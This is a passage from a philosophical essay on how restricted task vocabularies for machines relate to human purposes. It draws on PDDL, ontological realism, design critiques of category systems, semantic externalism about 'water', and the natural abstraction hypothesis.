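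PDDL's rules for what the user leaves unstated make the omissions more serious. If an action's listed effects don't mention a predicate, the planner treats it as unchanged, and by default it treats anything missing from the initial state description as false. So if the effects of moving a block don't include scratches, the planner's model will show no damage even when a robot arm scratches every block it moves. Still, the blocks domain is a reasonable counterexample to the idea that every vocabulary requires an understanding of people. A camera and some simple geometry could test "on" and "clear" without any information about why anybody wants a tower.

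Some of the manual's other examples use words that are harder to test. In one, an area can be shelled only if no friendly unit is there, so the plan first clears friendly forces out. In another, a train has to deliver beans that are not spoiled. In the planner, "friendly" is just a symbol, true of whichever units somebody has listed. That makes it easy to use but dangerous, because under the default rule a friendly unit that nobody listed counts as not friendly, and the planner will treat the precondition for shelling as met even if that unit is in the area.

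The original PDDL also let users write safety constraints, such as a rule against deleting files that are not backed up on tape. A plan could break such a rule partway through as long as it restored the condition by the end, and it didn't have to repair existing violations. ICAPS's *PDDL papers*, a history kept by the main planning conference, records that the subset of PDDL for the 2000 competition omitted safety constraints along with other features that had not come up in the contest. The features people happened to use therefore influenced what others could later express in PDDL, even though it was designed to be neutral.

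### Tying the words to the world

Nothing in the code above connects "on" with blocks. Someone could replace every name in it with a nonsense word, and the planner would find the same plans. *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (Zave and Jackson, 1997) examines this gap for software in general, and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* collects its definitions for students. A definition explains a formal term using other formal terms. Chains of definitions must end in designations, which are informal descriptions of what basic terms mean in the world outside the machine. One could define "clear" as having nothing on it, but "on" needs a designation, perhaps "x rests directly on the upper face of y".

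People write designations for other people to read, so they rely on a shared understanding that the formal language doesn't contain. Some words need more of this understanding than others. Two strangers applying the designation of "on" would rarely disagree, but they might disagree about whether "water from a household tap" includes water from a garden hose, water that has stood in a kettle, or water from a tap fed by a rain barrel. They would probably settle the question by asking what the classification was for.

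Zave and Jackson's framework also offers a way to keep purposes out of a vocabulary. They separate statements about how the environment is, or would be without the machine, from requirements, which are statements about how people would like the machine to make it. Both can use the same designated terms. For example, "the valve is open" means the same to a householder who wants a bath and to a plumber who wants a dry floor, although their requirements are opposite. A vocabulary of such terms is neutral in the sense that people who disagree can share it, but someone still had to decide which things, such as valves, were worth designating.

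### The realist reply

Realists think this view starts from a mistake about what an ontology describes. In *Beyond Concepts*, Smith (2004) objects to the common assumption among ontology engineers that an ontology is about concepts. People rarely define "concept" precisely, and concepts seem to be products of human thought, so an ontology of concepts may end up describing the people who made it. A biologist wants an ontology of cells, which existed long before anyone had a concept of them.

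In *Ontological realism* (2010), Smith and Ceusters develop this into a method for scientific ontologies. They distinguish types, such as electron, organism and planet, from mere collections, such as things that somebody has measured or organisms belonging to the King of Spain. Members of a type are alike because of what they are, while members of a mere collection share only something like a relation to a place or an observer. Concepts also multiply too easily. From "nausea" and "vomiting" one can form "nausea or vomiting", "neither nausea nor vomiting" and endless others, but the existence of two types doesn't imply a third. Groups that each choose their own combinations end up with data they can't merge.

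The realists' best evidence comes from categories that research has corrected. Doctors once grouped certain patients by facial features, and later found that these patients shared an extra copy of chromosome 21. "Diabetes" turned out to cover two different diseases. If people's purposes alone fixed the categories, it would be hard to explain how the categories could turn out to be wrong while the purposes stayed the same.

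By this method "tap-water" would not count as a type, because its samples have only their source in common. Smith and Ceusters would still allow such terms, but would define them from types, just as they define a thing that has been measured as the target of an act of measurement. Tap water would be, roughly, a portion of water that a tap has delivered. Terms for types go into a reference ontology, which covers the settled part of a science, and more specialised terms go into application ontologies built on top of it. This is useful advice for a task language because it keeps the terms that depend on particular uses in one place, where people can inspect them.

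Basic Formal Ontology, or BFO, supplies the top level of this scheme. It separates things that exist in their own right (a glass), things that depend on others (the glass's temperature) and processes (the glass filling). By 2010 about 75 life-science projects were building on it, and in 2021 ISO and IEC published it as part of an international standard for top-level ontologies. Another part of that standard contains DOLCE, which is meant to capture the categories behind ordinary language and common sense. The standards bodies evidently found both useful, so their approval can't show that BFO's divisions are the real ones.

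Merrill (2010) argued that many of Smith and Ceusters's criticisms of earlier practice were right and that some of their proposals were promising, but that none of this followed from their realism or required it. Smith and Ceusters replied that he had attacked views they didn't hold. They said their realism is a method and doesn't depend on whether types exist in any metaphysical sense. On their account, someone who disbelieves in types can treat talk of them as a way of speaking about scientists' beliefs or usage, and still get the full practical benefit. This is a good defence of the method. But if the method works equally well for people who deny that types exist, its success isn't evidence that categories are independent of people.

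Other critics doubt that realism amounts to a method. *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology* points out that both sides accept a world independent of human minds and disagree only about whether the categories are independent too. Telling biologists to base their ontologies on reality therefore gives them little guidance. *Realism for scientific ontologies* objects on more practical grounds to BFO's rule that every class must have real instances, because it can be hard to show whether things of some kind exist, and scientists need to communicate theories about them anyway.

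The rule is especially awkward for task languages, because a task usually concerns something that doesn't exist yet. *Proposed actions are no actions* addresses a version of this problem. A surgeon's planned operation may never take place, so a realist model has to distinguish the plan, which is a piece of information, from any actual operation. A chemist who wants a molecule that nobody has made can't point to an instance of it, but could still describe it by its atoms and bonds, which have plenty of instances. Realism can therefore accommodate new things if people can describe them in terms of things that already exist.

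### Choosing among real categories

Even if the realists are right that the world divides into types, a designer with room for 50 objects has to choose from many more types than that. Pipes and aquifers both exist, so the designer needs another reason to include one over the other. Realism can rule out bad entries, such as organisms belonging to the King of Spain, and correct definitions that get the facts wrong, but it doesn't rank the good entries by importance.

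Smith and Ceusters leave the decision about which terms refer to types to the scientists in each field, and say there is no simple recipe for it. They also advise builders to stay consistent with the ontologies that already exist, and accept that the first to arrive in a field gain presumptive rights over those who follow. This makes good sense for merging data. It also means that the early builders' choices persist for reasons that have little to do with nature. Having a language model draft the ontology doesn't avoid the choice, since somebody has to supply the competency questions. If the model makes up its own questions, it will probably draw on human writing about what is worth asking. (Whether very different learners would arrive at the same categories is a separate matter, and even if they would, they could still choose different ones for a short list.)

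The realists' most promising response is to avoid short lists. A reference ontology for chemistry tries to cover the settled part of the subject, including many substances that no particular user cares about. Its selection follows the history of chemistry, which human interests certainly influenced, but it reveals much less about the system's users than a list of 50 household liquids would. The drawback is that the sentences need more detail, because someone choosing from millions of substances has to specify exactly which one they want and what should happen to it. With a short list, the designer has already made most of that choice for them.

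## The view that a fixed menu of choices carries its designers' priorities

The designer of a short list usually works for an institution, such as a hospital, an airline or a water company. Researchers in design studies, who look at how people make and use technology, argue that a restricted vocabulary reflects that institution's priorities, which may differ from those of the people who have to use it. If they are right, it is slightly misleading to call the contents of a task language "human values", because the contents are closer to the values of one company or profession.

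### Three sources of bias

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an influential account of how such priorities get into software. They called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they distinguished three sources of bias. Pre-existing bias comes from attitudes and practices that existed before the system, whether or not the designers meant to include them. Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or from the way designers solve a technical problem. Emergent bias appears only after people start using the system, usually because society has changed or the users differ from those the designers expected.

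One of their cases was a menu of flights. In the 1980s, American Airlines' Sabre and United Airlines' Apollo were the dominant reservation systems in American travel agencies. An agent typed in a route and got back a list that ranked trips on a single airline higher. For a traveller flying American from Phoenix to London with a change in New York, the list would put American's own flight to London above the British Airways one, although the traveller had to change planes either way. This hurt foreign airlines, which had few flights inside the United States. The screen made things worse, because it showed only a handful of flights at a time and agents made about 90% of their bookings from the first screen. Agents could still book British Airways, but the ranking rule and the small screen made it much less likely.

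*Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020) connects this kind of work to later debates about fairness in machine learning. It concludes that people have a duty to address both the bias in the software and its social origins, which an engineer can't address by editing a list.

### Reorganising work so that a computer can record it

A menu can also change the activity it describes. *Surveillance and capture* (1994), by the computer scientist Philip Agre, contrasts two ways of thinking about privacy. In the familiar one, somebody is watching. In the other, which Agre called the capture model, organisations rearrange what people do so that computers can track it.

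Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, described the method in five stages, partly using the example of a library. An analyst first reduces the activity to basic things and acts, such as readers, books, checking out, returning and declaring missing. The analyst then writes a grammar of action, which is a set of rules that generates every permitted sequence of acts, as a formal grammar generates sentences. Next, the library imposes the grammar, perhaps by installing a theft detector and posting a guard by the door so that no book leaves unless someone has checked it out. Bar codes and scanners then record each act. Finally, people put the accumulated records to other uses, including marketing, quality control and judging employees' performance.

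After the third stage the vocabulary fits the activity well, partly because people have changed what they do. Suppose a library's readers used to pass borrowed books directly to their friends. The grammar has no act for this, so the first reader now has to return the book before the second can check it out. Someone who studied the library a year later would find that "return" and "check out" accurately described what readers did, and might wrongly conclude that the analyst had simply discovered these categories. A good fit between categories and behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the categories fit before the analyst introduced them.

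Agre treated this as a trade-off. A system that imposes more structure can do more for its users, but they have to enter more data, lose flexibility, and may use the system only superficially. Designers can avoid imposing a grammar by having the machine infer what people are doing from rough cues. He thought this reasonable where mistakes do little harm, as with a public display that tracks which way passers-by turn their heads to infer which topics interest them. It would be a poor way to give instructions to a domain-restricted system, since inferring what users want requires a human model.

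### The Coordinator

The best-known argument over such a menu was about The Coordinator, an office message system that Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores developed in the 1980s. It was based on speech act theory, which treats speaking as a way of doing things such as requesting and promising. Winograd and Flores didn't expect software to work out from ordinary text which of these a sender was doing, so they had the sender pick a label from a small set. The sender also typed the content and entered how the message related in time to earlier and expected ones. If a manager requested a report by Friday and a colleague replied with a promise, the program could track the promise and warn them when the deadline approached.

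Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, argued that this design carried "an agenda of discipline and control". In real conversation, a remark's meaning depends partly on how the hearer takes it. "Could you look at this?" may turn out to be a request for a signature or an invitation to chat about a draft. The Coordinator required the sender to decide the meaning beforehand, and it kept a record that others could later use to hold the sender to account. Suchman compared its designers' faith in simple categories to training painters to use only primary colours.

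She also drew on the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who had studied American teenagers and their cars. Adults categorized them as "teenagers", but they made their own category, "hotrodder", and decided who belonged to it and how a member should behave. Suchman concluded that people who control a system of categories have some control over the people in it, and that refusing the categories can be a form of resistance.

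Some of Suchman's best evidence came from the designers of The Coordinator. Flores, Winograd and two colleagues had written that it worked best in organisations whose users were fairly confident of their own position and power. Suchman concluded that it helped to reproduce an existing order rather than create cooperation where there was none.

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with the example of his grandfather's small business. At first his grandfather paid expenses from his pocket and put customers' money into the same pocket. As the business grew he needed systematic records, partly because the tax authorities required more than his recollection. Winograd argued that if every firm invented its own accounting, no two firms could match their books or complete a deal. Bookkeeping is a discipline in Suchman's sense, and it allows kinds of cooperation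 that would otherwise not exist. He added that programs can work only with explicit typologies, and that labelling a conversation doesn't prevent anyone from studying it in other ways, just as dance notation doesn't prevent people from studying dance.

He conceded that the approach had succeeded much better in managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than among researchers at a telecommunications laboratory, whose work was less structured to begin with. He also agreed that people must take part in representing their own work, and that believing any representation captures everything meaningful is "a dangerous form of blindness".

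In *Speech Acts and Voices*, her reply to Winograd and a dozen other commentators, Suchman (1995) accepted that categories can enable people as well as constrain them, but her concern was who defines the categories and who gets categorised. She read The Coordinator's scheme as managerial but did not think that alone made it oppressive; she objected that the designers had presented managers' concerns as universal features of human communication. She also did not think a test of the software's effectiveness would settle the argument, because members of an organisation disagree about what counts as effective.

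The evidence on both sides is thin. Suchman based her critique on the designers' writings, as she acknowledged, and Winograd was reporting experience with his own system. But his bookkeeping example seems to support her narrower claim. A ledger records what owners, creditors and tax collectors need to know, but not whether the grandfather was patient with his customers. The example also shows that a menu can carry an institution's priorities and still be worth having for nearly everyone who uses it.

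### Nurses who wrote their own list

If the problem is who defines the categories, it should shrink when people define their own. The Nursing Interventions Classification, which nursing researchers in Iowa created to describe what nurses do, is a fair test. Its original version listed 336 interventions, such as "Cough Enhancement" and "Epidural Analgesia Administration", each with a definition and a set of activities.

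They had a practical reason to want the list. Hospitals often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room, and some removed nurses' notes from a patient's file after discharge and eventually destroyed them. According to Bowker, Star and Spasser's *Classifying Nursing Work*, work missing from large information systems "cannot be evaluated, accounted for, and/or rewarded". For example, if a nurse spends twenty minutes calming a frightened patient, the accounts don't show that work.

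Listing the work creates the opposite danger. Once managers can see it in separate pieces, they can give the pieces that look unskilled to lower-paid staff. The Iowa team responded by naming the interventions precisely and leaving the activities within them fairly loose. The team used this vagueness to protect nurses from too much scrutiny, though an engineer might see it as a defect in the vocabulary.

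Even so, the list did not represent all nurses equally. One critic, William Cody, accused the team of standardising the language of a single school of nursing theory and excluding the others. Nurses at a site that tried the system and the new computers it ran on said they felt they had gone from experts to novices. So when a profession writes its own menu, the dispute about priorities continues within the profession, where it may be easier to settle.

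Bowker and colleagues also describe two problems that apply to almost any menu. First, the team sometimes suspected nurses of choosing whatever appeared on the screen instead of searching for the right term, much as travel agents booked from the first screen. If so, the records would partly reflect the screen's layout, and a planner could mistake this for information about patients. Second, it is hard to prove that the list leaves out something important, because the proof requires records of the missing item, and the records use the list's own categories.

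Bowker and Star did not oppose classification on these grounds. Their 1999 book *Sorting Things Out*, which Morville quotes in a work of the same name, says that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another" and that this is inescapable rather than inherently bad.

### What nobody can ask for in three slots

Suppose a water company commissioned the three-slot language, and its six conditions are SAFE, USEFUL, COMPLETE, FAST, CHEAP and CLEAR. The lawyers asked for SAFE, the accountants for CHEAP and the plant's managers for FAST. Somebody added CLEAR because customers complain about cloudy water. USEFUL and COMPLETE came from an older system, and nobody remembers why.

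A customer can't ask for better-tasting water, nor can a neighbour ask for the plant to use less energy. The sentence form also has room for only one condition, so nobody can ask for water that is both SAFE and CHEAP. Letting users combine any of the six conditions would raise the number of possible sentences from 2,400 to 8 × 50 × 63 = 25,200 without adding any words. If the company allowed only one condition because its control panel had a narrow display, the limit is technical bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense. If the company then sells the system to an aquarium, where SAFE still means safe for an adult to drink, the mismatch is emergent bias and will harm the fish.

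The obvious remedy is to add a seventh condition, OTHER. This is easy on a paper form, because a clerk only has to file the answer. A machine has to act on PURIFY tap-water OTHER, and OTHER doesn't specify when to stop. The company could have the system refuse the task and log the attempt, or pass it to a chemist who asks what the customer wants. Both options work without a human model, but they are slow, and they only help if somebody reads the log or the chemist responds. The system could instead accept a typed explanation, which gives users the most freedom but probably brings back the human model.

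Even a neglected OTHER option would help prove what the menu omits, because the ordinary logs record only which of the 2,400 sentences people chose. If customers could choose OTHER and a chemist noted their requests, the company might discover that 300 of them had asked about taste.

### Priorities, costs and habits

Until someone asks about taste, its absence from the menu is hard to interpret. The company may not care how its water tastes. But it may instead lack a cheap way to measure taste, the panel may have space for only six buttons, or the designer may have copied an old list. Engineers leave things out for all these reasons, and PDDL's loss of its safety constraints hardly shows that planning researchers were indifferent to safety.

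Defenders of the view can reply that cost is also a matter of priorities, since a company that cared enough about taste would pay for the instrument. This is partly true, but if every omission counts as a priority, the view applies equally to a company that considered taste and rejected it and to one that never thought of it. The view then adds little to the origin claim.

Choices made under the same constraint are more informative about designers' priorities. If there is space for six buttons and the company picks CLEAR over TASTE when both would cost the same, the choice is evidence of what the company values. The evidence is stronger if the company has heard from the 300 customers and still doesn't change the menu. Sabre's preference for single-airline trips is better evidence of its owner's interests than the small screen is, because the screen limited how many flights an agent could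 see at once but didn't determine which ones came first.

How much a menu's priorities matter also depends on whether people can work around the menu. Field reports on The Coordinator described users who adopted some parts of it and ignored others, and they could always talk in person instead. The water company's customers can instruct the machine only through the menu, so they will probably use the nearest word that works. If PURIFY tap-water COMPLETE happens to produce better-tasting water, people who care about taste will start choosing COMPLETE, and the company will record their preference as growing demand for completeness.

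## The view that a task word gets its meaning from the people who use it

Suppose the water company's customers go on choosing COMPLETE for the taste, until nearly everyone who presses the button wants better-tasting water and the staff who read the logs understand the word that way too. The machine and its stored numbers have not changed. Many philosophers would still accept that the word's meaning has changed, because they think meaning depends partly on a speaker's community and surroundings. This view, called semantic externalism, has been dominant since the 1980s. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sarah Sawyer says in the New Statesman (2025), though the linguist Noam Chomsky rejects externalism.

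If externalists are right, people help determine the meaning of every word in a task language. The implications for the machine that receives the words are less obvious.

### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, argued that a speaker's understanding of a word does not fix its extension. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like Earth and where some people speak English. The liquid in its lakes and rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lived on Earth, and his duplicate on Twin Earth had exactly the same thoughts and feelings when they said "water". Putnam concluded that Oscar's word nevertheless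 applied to H₂O and his duplicate's to XYZ, about fifty years before chemists could have discovered the difference.

He explains this by how people teach such words. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that water is whatever is the same liquid as this. Finding out what makes something the same liquid may take a great deal of research, and the answer depends on what is actually in the glass.

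Other speakers also help determine what a person's words mean. Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were identical. His word "elm" still applied only to elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell the difference. Similarly, most people who wear gold rings don't know how to test for gold, but they can take a doubtful ring to somebody who does. Putnam called this reliance on other speakers the division of linguistic labour.

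Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) isolates the community's part in meaning with an example in which only the community changes. A man who has had arthritis for years, and knows a fair amount about it, tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis only affects joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers certain complaints of the thigh, so his remark could have been true. Burge concludes that the man's beliefs would differ as well as the meaning of his words, since in the second community he would have no beliefs about arthritis, only about the broader condition people there call "arthritis".

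### Two identical purifiers

A machine can take the patient's place. Suppose a water purifier receives the word "tap-water" as the number 17 and applies 17 to any liquid whose mineral and chlorine levels fall within certain ranges. The company sells one purifier to a town where people call anything from a kitchen tap "tap water", and an identical one to a town with many private wells, where people reserve the term for the public supply. In each town, somebody tests chlorinated well water from a kitchen tap, and the purifier classifies it as 17. On the externalist account, the first purifier is right and the second is wrong, even though there is no internal difference between them.

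So the meaning of a machine's word can depend on people even if nothing in the machine describes people. The two purifiers store exactly the same information, yet 17 means different things in the two towns, so the difference can't consist of anything they store. This blocks the argument that a machine must contain a human model because its words get their meaning from human practice, and externalism therefore doesn't support the containment claim. It does add to the origin claim, because on this view people maintain a word's meaning long after they have made the word.

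The mineral and chlorine ranges may well carry some information about people, because somebody chose them to match tap water, but they would carry just as much if externalism were false.

### What counts as water

Externalists hold that the world and the community both help fix what a word applies to, and how much each contributes matters to a designer. If chemistry fixes what "water" applies to, the designer can supply a sample and leave a capable chemistry system to work out the rest. This requires ordinary kinds to match scientific ones, an assumption that *Water is not H2O*, a paper in the philosophy of language, identifies as important to the whole externalist programme.

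Putnam wrote that two samples are the same liquid if both are liquids and they agree in their important physical properties, and that "Importance is an interest-relative notion." Usually the important property is what the liquid is made of. But "water" can mean chemically pure water in one conversation and the stuff in Lake Michigan in another, and he allowed that someone using XYZ as water may sometimes call it water. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that these concessions undermine his verdict on Twin Earth, because they force him to replace a single notion of "same substance" with several, each relative to a theory.

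In *Semantic Internalism*, Pietroski quotes at length Chomsky's best-known counterexample, which compares two cups. Someone fills the first with water from a tap and dips a tea bag into it, which makes it a cup of tea. The second is filled from a tap whose reservoir has had tea dumped into it, perhaps as a new kind of purifier. That cup contains water, even if a chemist could not distinguish its contents from those of the first.

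Pietroski found the same problem with ordinary drinks. Tea is about 99.7% H₂O, according to figures from the US Department of Agriculture, and diet cola is about 99.5%. Water from his own well was 99.4% H₂O in a laboratory analysis. Sea water of average salinity is only 96.5% H₂O, less than espresso at 97.8%. Any threshold low enough to count sea water as water therefore also counts tea, diet cola and espresso. If some impurities matter more than others, then something other than the amount of H₂O determines what counts as water.

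A critic in *Many a slip between cup and lip* (Times Higher Education) called Chomsky's example an illusion that depends on a non-standard definition of water. That objection may be fair for the reservoir, a case nobody has encountered, but it doesn't answer the case of the sea.

The psychologist Barbara Malt had already tested whether people's use of the word "water" follows their beliefs about chemistry. *Water Is Not H2O* (Malt, 1994) reports four experiments with 159 undergraduates. Participants judged how much H₂O there was in various liquids, some of which English speakers call water and some of which they don't. If people think of water as H₂O, the liquids they call "water" should be the ones they believe contain it, or contain the most of it. The results fit neither prediction well. On average, participants judged tea to be 91% H₂O and salt water only 83%. Both figures are too low,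 but tea does contain a higher proportion of H₂O than salt water, so ignorance of chemistry doesn't explain why people call salt water "water" but not tea.

Malt also collected ratings of how typical each liquid was and how similar the liquids were to one another. These suggested that a liquid's use, location and source may affect whether people count it as water. In a further test, people's judgments of which sentences sounded acceptable suggested that "water" has a stricter sense that does depend on H₂O, alongside the looser everyday one. If externalists are right that a whole community can be mistaken, undergraduates' ratings can't show what the word really applies to. But they are good evidence of how people would use "water" in an instruction, which a designer has to deal with whichever theory is true.

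People's reactions to Twin Earth itself also suggest that "water" has two senses. In four experiments reported in *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that people tended to agree that the liquid is water in one sense but not truly water at all in another, so they don't simply share Putnam's verdict that it isn't water. Segal sets out the challenge posed by this kind of case: if tea both is and is not in the extension of "water", the notion of an extension seems to collapse. Pietroski accepts roughly that conclusion. In his view, the word gives speakers access to a family of related concepts, including the chemist's, and has no single set of liquids as its extension.

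A task language can handle this because its designer can choose one of the senses. Once somebody has chosen the number, a chemical test can determine whether a sample is "H₂O with less than 0.1% of anything else". "Tap-water" is harder because it names a source, and no test of the liquid alone could separate Chomsky's two cups. But the purifier could record where each sample came from, which requires no knowledge of people. A rule such as "whatever arrived through the supply pipe, with nothing added since" classifies both cups correctly.

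The designer's rule fails when a hiker fills a bottle at a tap and drops in a purifying tablet. Most people would still call the result water, though they wouldn't call the tea water, and the obvious difference is what the tablet and the tea bag are for. The designer can fix the rule by listing permitted additives, but the list will be incomplete once someone invents a new one.

### Whether a machine's words refer to anything

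Some philosophers would say that the purifier's 17 doesn't mean anything, and that only the people around it mean things. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever disagree in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They ask, for instance, what could make the output of a program that scores loan applicants be about a particular person's credit risk. They argue that externalist theories could answer this if philosophers restated them more abstractly, without the features that apply only to human speakers.

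Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to systems that learn from text. Putnam could hardly recognise an elm, yet his word "elm" referred to elms. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's word may refer to elms too, even though the model has never seen one, because the text it learned from has a natural history that leads back to people who dealt with real trees.

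The main objection is that someone who borrows a word has to intend to use it as others do, an intention that Putnam had and the model may lack. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes this objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, citing Saul Kripke, another founder of externalism, who thought that a speaker needs a deferential intention to take over a word's reference from the community. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam also required an intention to refer to the same stuff as other speakers, and that it remains controversial whether language models could have one.

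Koch argued in 2025 that a model's text can inherit reference from its training data, at least for proper names and certain basic terms. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) treats this as a serious answer to the objection that models lack perception, but argues that a history of human use doesn't fully explain meaning. For example, a word's meaning may also depend on its relations to other words.

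*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) separates the meaning of a text from the abilities of the system that produces it. It argues that even an n-gram model, which chooses each word using counts of which words followed the previous few, produces meaningful text. If so, meaningful output is very weak evidence that a system has a model of humans, since a table of word counts contains no representation of anyone's wishes as such.

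The dispute matters less for a task language than for a chatbot, because a person issues the instruction. The customer who presses the "tap-water" button means something by it, whether or not the machine does. The strictest view of machine meaning would put information about people back into the machine. If 17 can mean tap water only in a system that intends to use words as its community does, then the system needs some representation of that community. Putnam also thought that nobody has properly acquired a word without knowing the conventional idea that goes with it. A man who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger hasn't acquired "tiger", although the word still applies to tigers when he uses it. The conventional idea of water surely includes that people drink it. A purifier that lacks this information may not have the word "water" by Putnam's standard, but it could still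 purify water.

### Behaviour and correctness

Internalists think a science of language or mind should study what is inside the speaker. In 1980 the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a version of this approach, methodological solipsism, which identifies mental states by their relations to other internal states and ignores the person's surroundings. Chomsky is an internalist too. According to *Mind Language and the Limits of Inquiry*, he repeatedly rejects the intuitions behind both Twin Earth and Burge's arthritis case.

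Internalists would argue that the two purifiers do the same thing when given the same sample, so the difference between the towns explains nothing about what the machines do. Putnam seems to have accepted something similar about people at one time. *Chomsky 1992 (Part 4)*, a set of course notes, mentions Putnam's example of a person teleported to a distant galaxy identical to ours, with counterparts of their friends. The traveller would presumably carry on as usual, although their words would have been about the people left behind.

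This seems right about behaviour, and it is good news for anyone worried about human models. The danger that a system will manipulate its inspectors depends on what it can represent and compute. The community that gives 17 its meaning affects that danger only if facts about the community have reached the system through its training data, design or sensors.

But someone who sets a task wants to know whether the machine has carried out its instruction, as well as what it will do. The purifier in the second town does exactly what its twin does, yet it processes a sample that its owner would have told it to leave alone. An engineer cannot tell whether it has carried out its instruction without knowing what the instruction meant in that town, and inspecting the machine will not reveal this.

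### A second set of taps

A difference between what people mean by a word and how the system applies it can go unnoticed until a new case arises. Suppose a city short of water fits every house with a second set of taps, which supply treated rainwater for gardens and toilets. When a customer sends the instruction PURIFY tap-water SAFE, the system has to determine whether "tap-water" includes the rainwater.

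If the system uses a fixed definition, such as "any water that a tap has delivered", the rainwater counts as tap water, and the system doesn't use a human model. The people in the house may never call it tap water, but the system could not detect the disagreement. Putnam expected such mistakes because he thought a working test for water only picks out some normal samples as a standard. Anything that resembles those samples in the important respects is then water, on his view, even if it fails the test.

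Alternatively, the system could ask an expert. Putnam could use the word "elm" while knowing very little about elms and perhaps less about botanists, and the system could do the same with its task words. It would need somewhere to send the question, a format for the answer and a rule for when to ask, such as whenever a sample comes from a pipe it has no record of. This requires almost no model of humans. The right person to ask depends on the word. An expert on gold knows a laboratory test for it, which a good chemistry system could run itself, so the system could become one of the experts. For "tap water", the expert might be a clerk at the water company, because no laboratory test settles what counts as tap water.

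Asking experts is slow, however, and a system that produces thousands of new mixtures a day would soon overwhelm them. Its designers might then train a classifier on the experts' past answers and consult that instead. Because the classifier predicts what people will say, the system would now contain a human model, though perhaps a very narrow one. A program that only predicts whether a clerk would call something tap water need not represent what the clerk hopes or fears. It would have to learn more about people to handle cases like the tablet and the tea bag, where the answer seems to depend on why somebody added them.

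The system could also extend the word itself, by grouping the new liquid with the known samples it most resembles. If it is trying to match what people would say, it again has to predict their judgments, and McDowell's argument about evaluative words suggests that for SAFE it would also need to understand their concerns. If it goes by physical resemblance, it needs no model of people, but it will group the tea from the reservoir with the tea from the pot. For many of the language's 50 objects, this would hardly matter. Chemists who ask for ethanol usually care about its composition, so a system that sorts liquids by composition will mostly agree with them without any information about them.

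## The view that the world itself supplies categories for stating tasks

A machine with no information about chemists would still have reason to sort liquids by composition, because composition predicts what happens when liquids mix. Some AI safety researchers think most useful categories are like this. Like realists in ontology engineering, they believe some categories exist regardless of what anyone uses them for, but they also predict that very different minds will end up using the same ones. If they are right, people could state tasks in categories that they and the machine already share, without designing those categories around human ends.

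### Three claims about natural abstractions

A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, the independent alignment researcher divides his natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims:

- The physical world has a broad class of abstractions on which many different kinds of mind will converge.
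- These are, for the most part, the abstractions that people use.
- They come mostly from information that stays relevant at a distance.

The first claim could be true and the second false if people had missed most of the natural categories. A task language needs both claims to be true, since people can't give instructions in categories they don't have.

Wentworth's mathematical work mainly concerns the third claim. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but someone across the room can describe its position and orientation with about six numbers, plus a few more for the lid. Noise wipes out nearly everything else about the particles before it can affect anything far away. Wentworth's telephone theorem applies to worlds like ours, in which things directly affect only their neighbours. In such a world, information matters over long distances only if it passes almost perfectly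 from each place to the next. In a gearbox, for example, the first gear affects the last through its speed, not through the jiggling of its atoms.

He also points out that babies learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. He roughly estimates that learning to recognise apples in images by brute force, with every possible way of sorting the images still open, would take about 2 to the power of a million examples. Babies must therefore have a fairly short list of candidate categories before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share the same candidates, but weaker evidence that machines would share them too, because people also have the same type of brain.

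Wentworth doesn't expect every human concept to be natural. He also admits that his framework can't yet handle mathematical concepts such as groups and fields, although he thinks they are clearly natural.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn part of this idea into a theorem in *Natural Latents*. A latent variable is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, predict the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows his can work out hers.

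They call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Real cases usually meet these conditions only approximately, so the theorem also has a version that allows small errors. The standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas are nearly independent, and any reasonably large chunk reveals the temperature. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph meets only the second condition. Almost any patch of the frame reveals the colour, but the colour doesn't explain why the patches line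 up to form a frame.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The exact case has a short proof. If Alice's variable is natural, she can compute it as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂), and the two answers always agree. Given the value of Bob's variable, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's variable has a single value for each value of Bob's.

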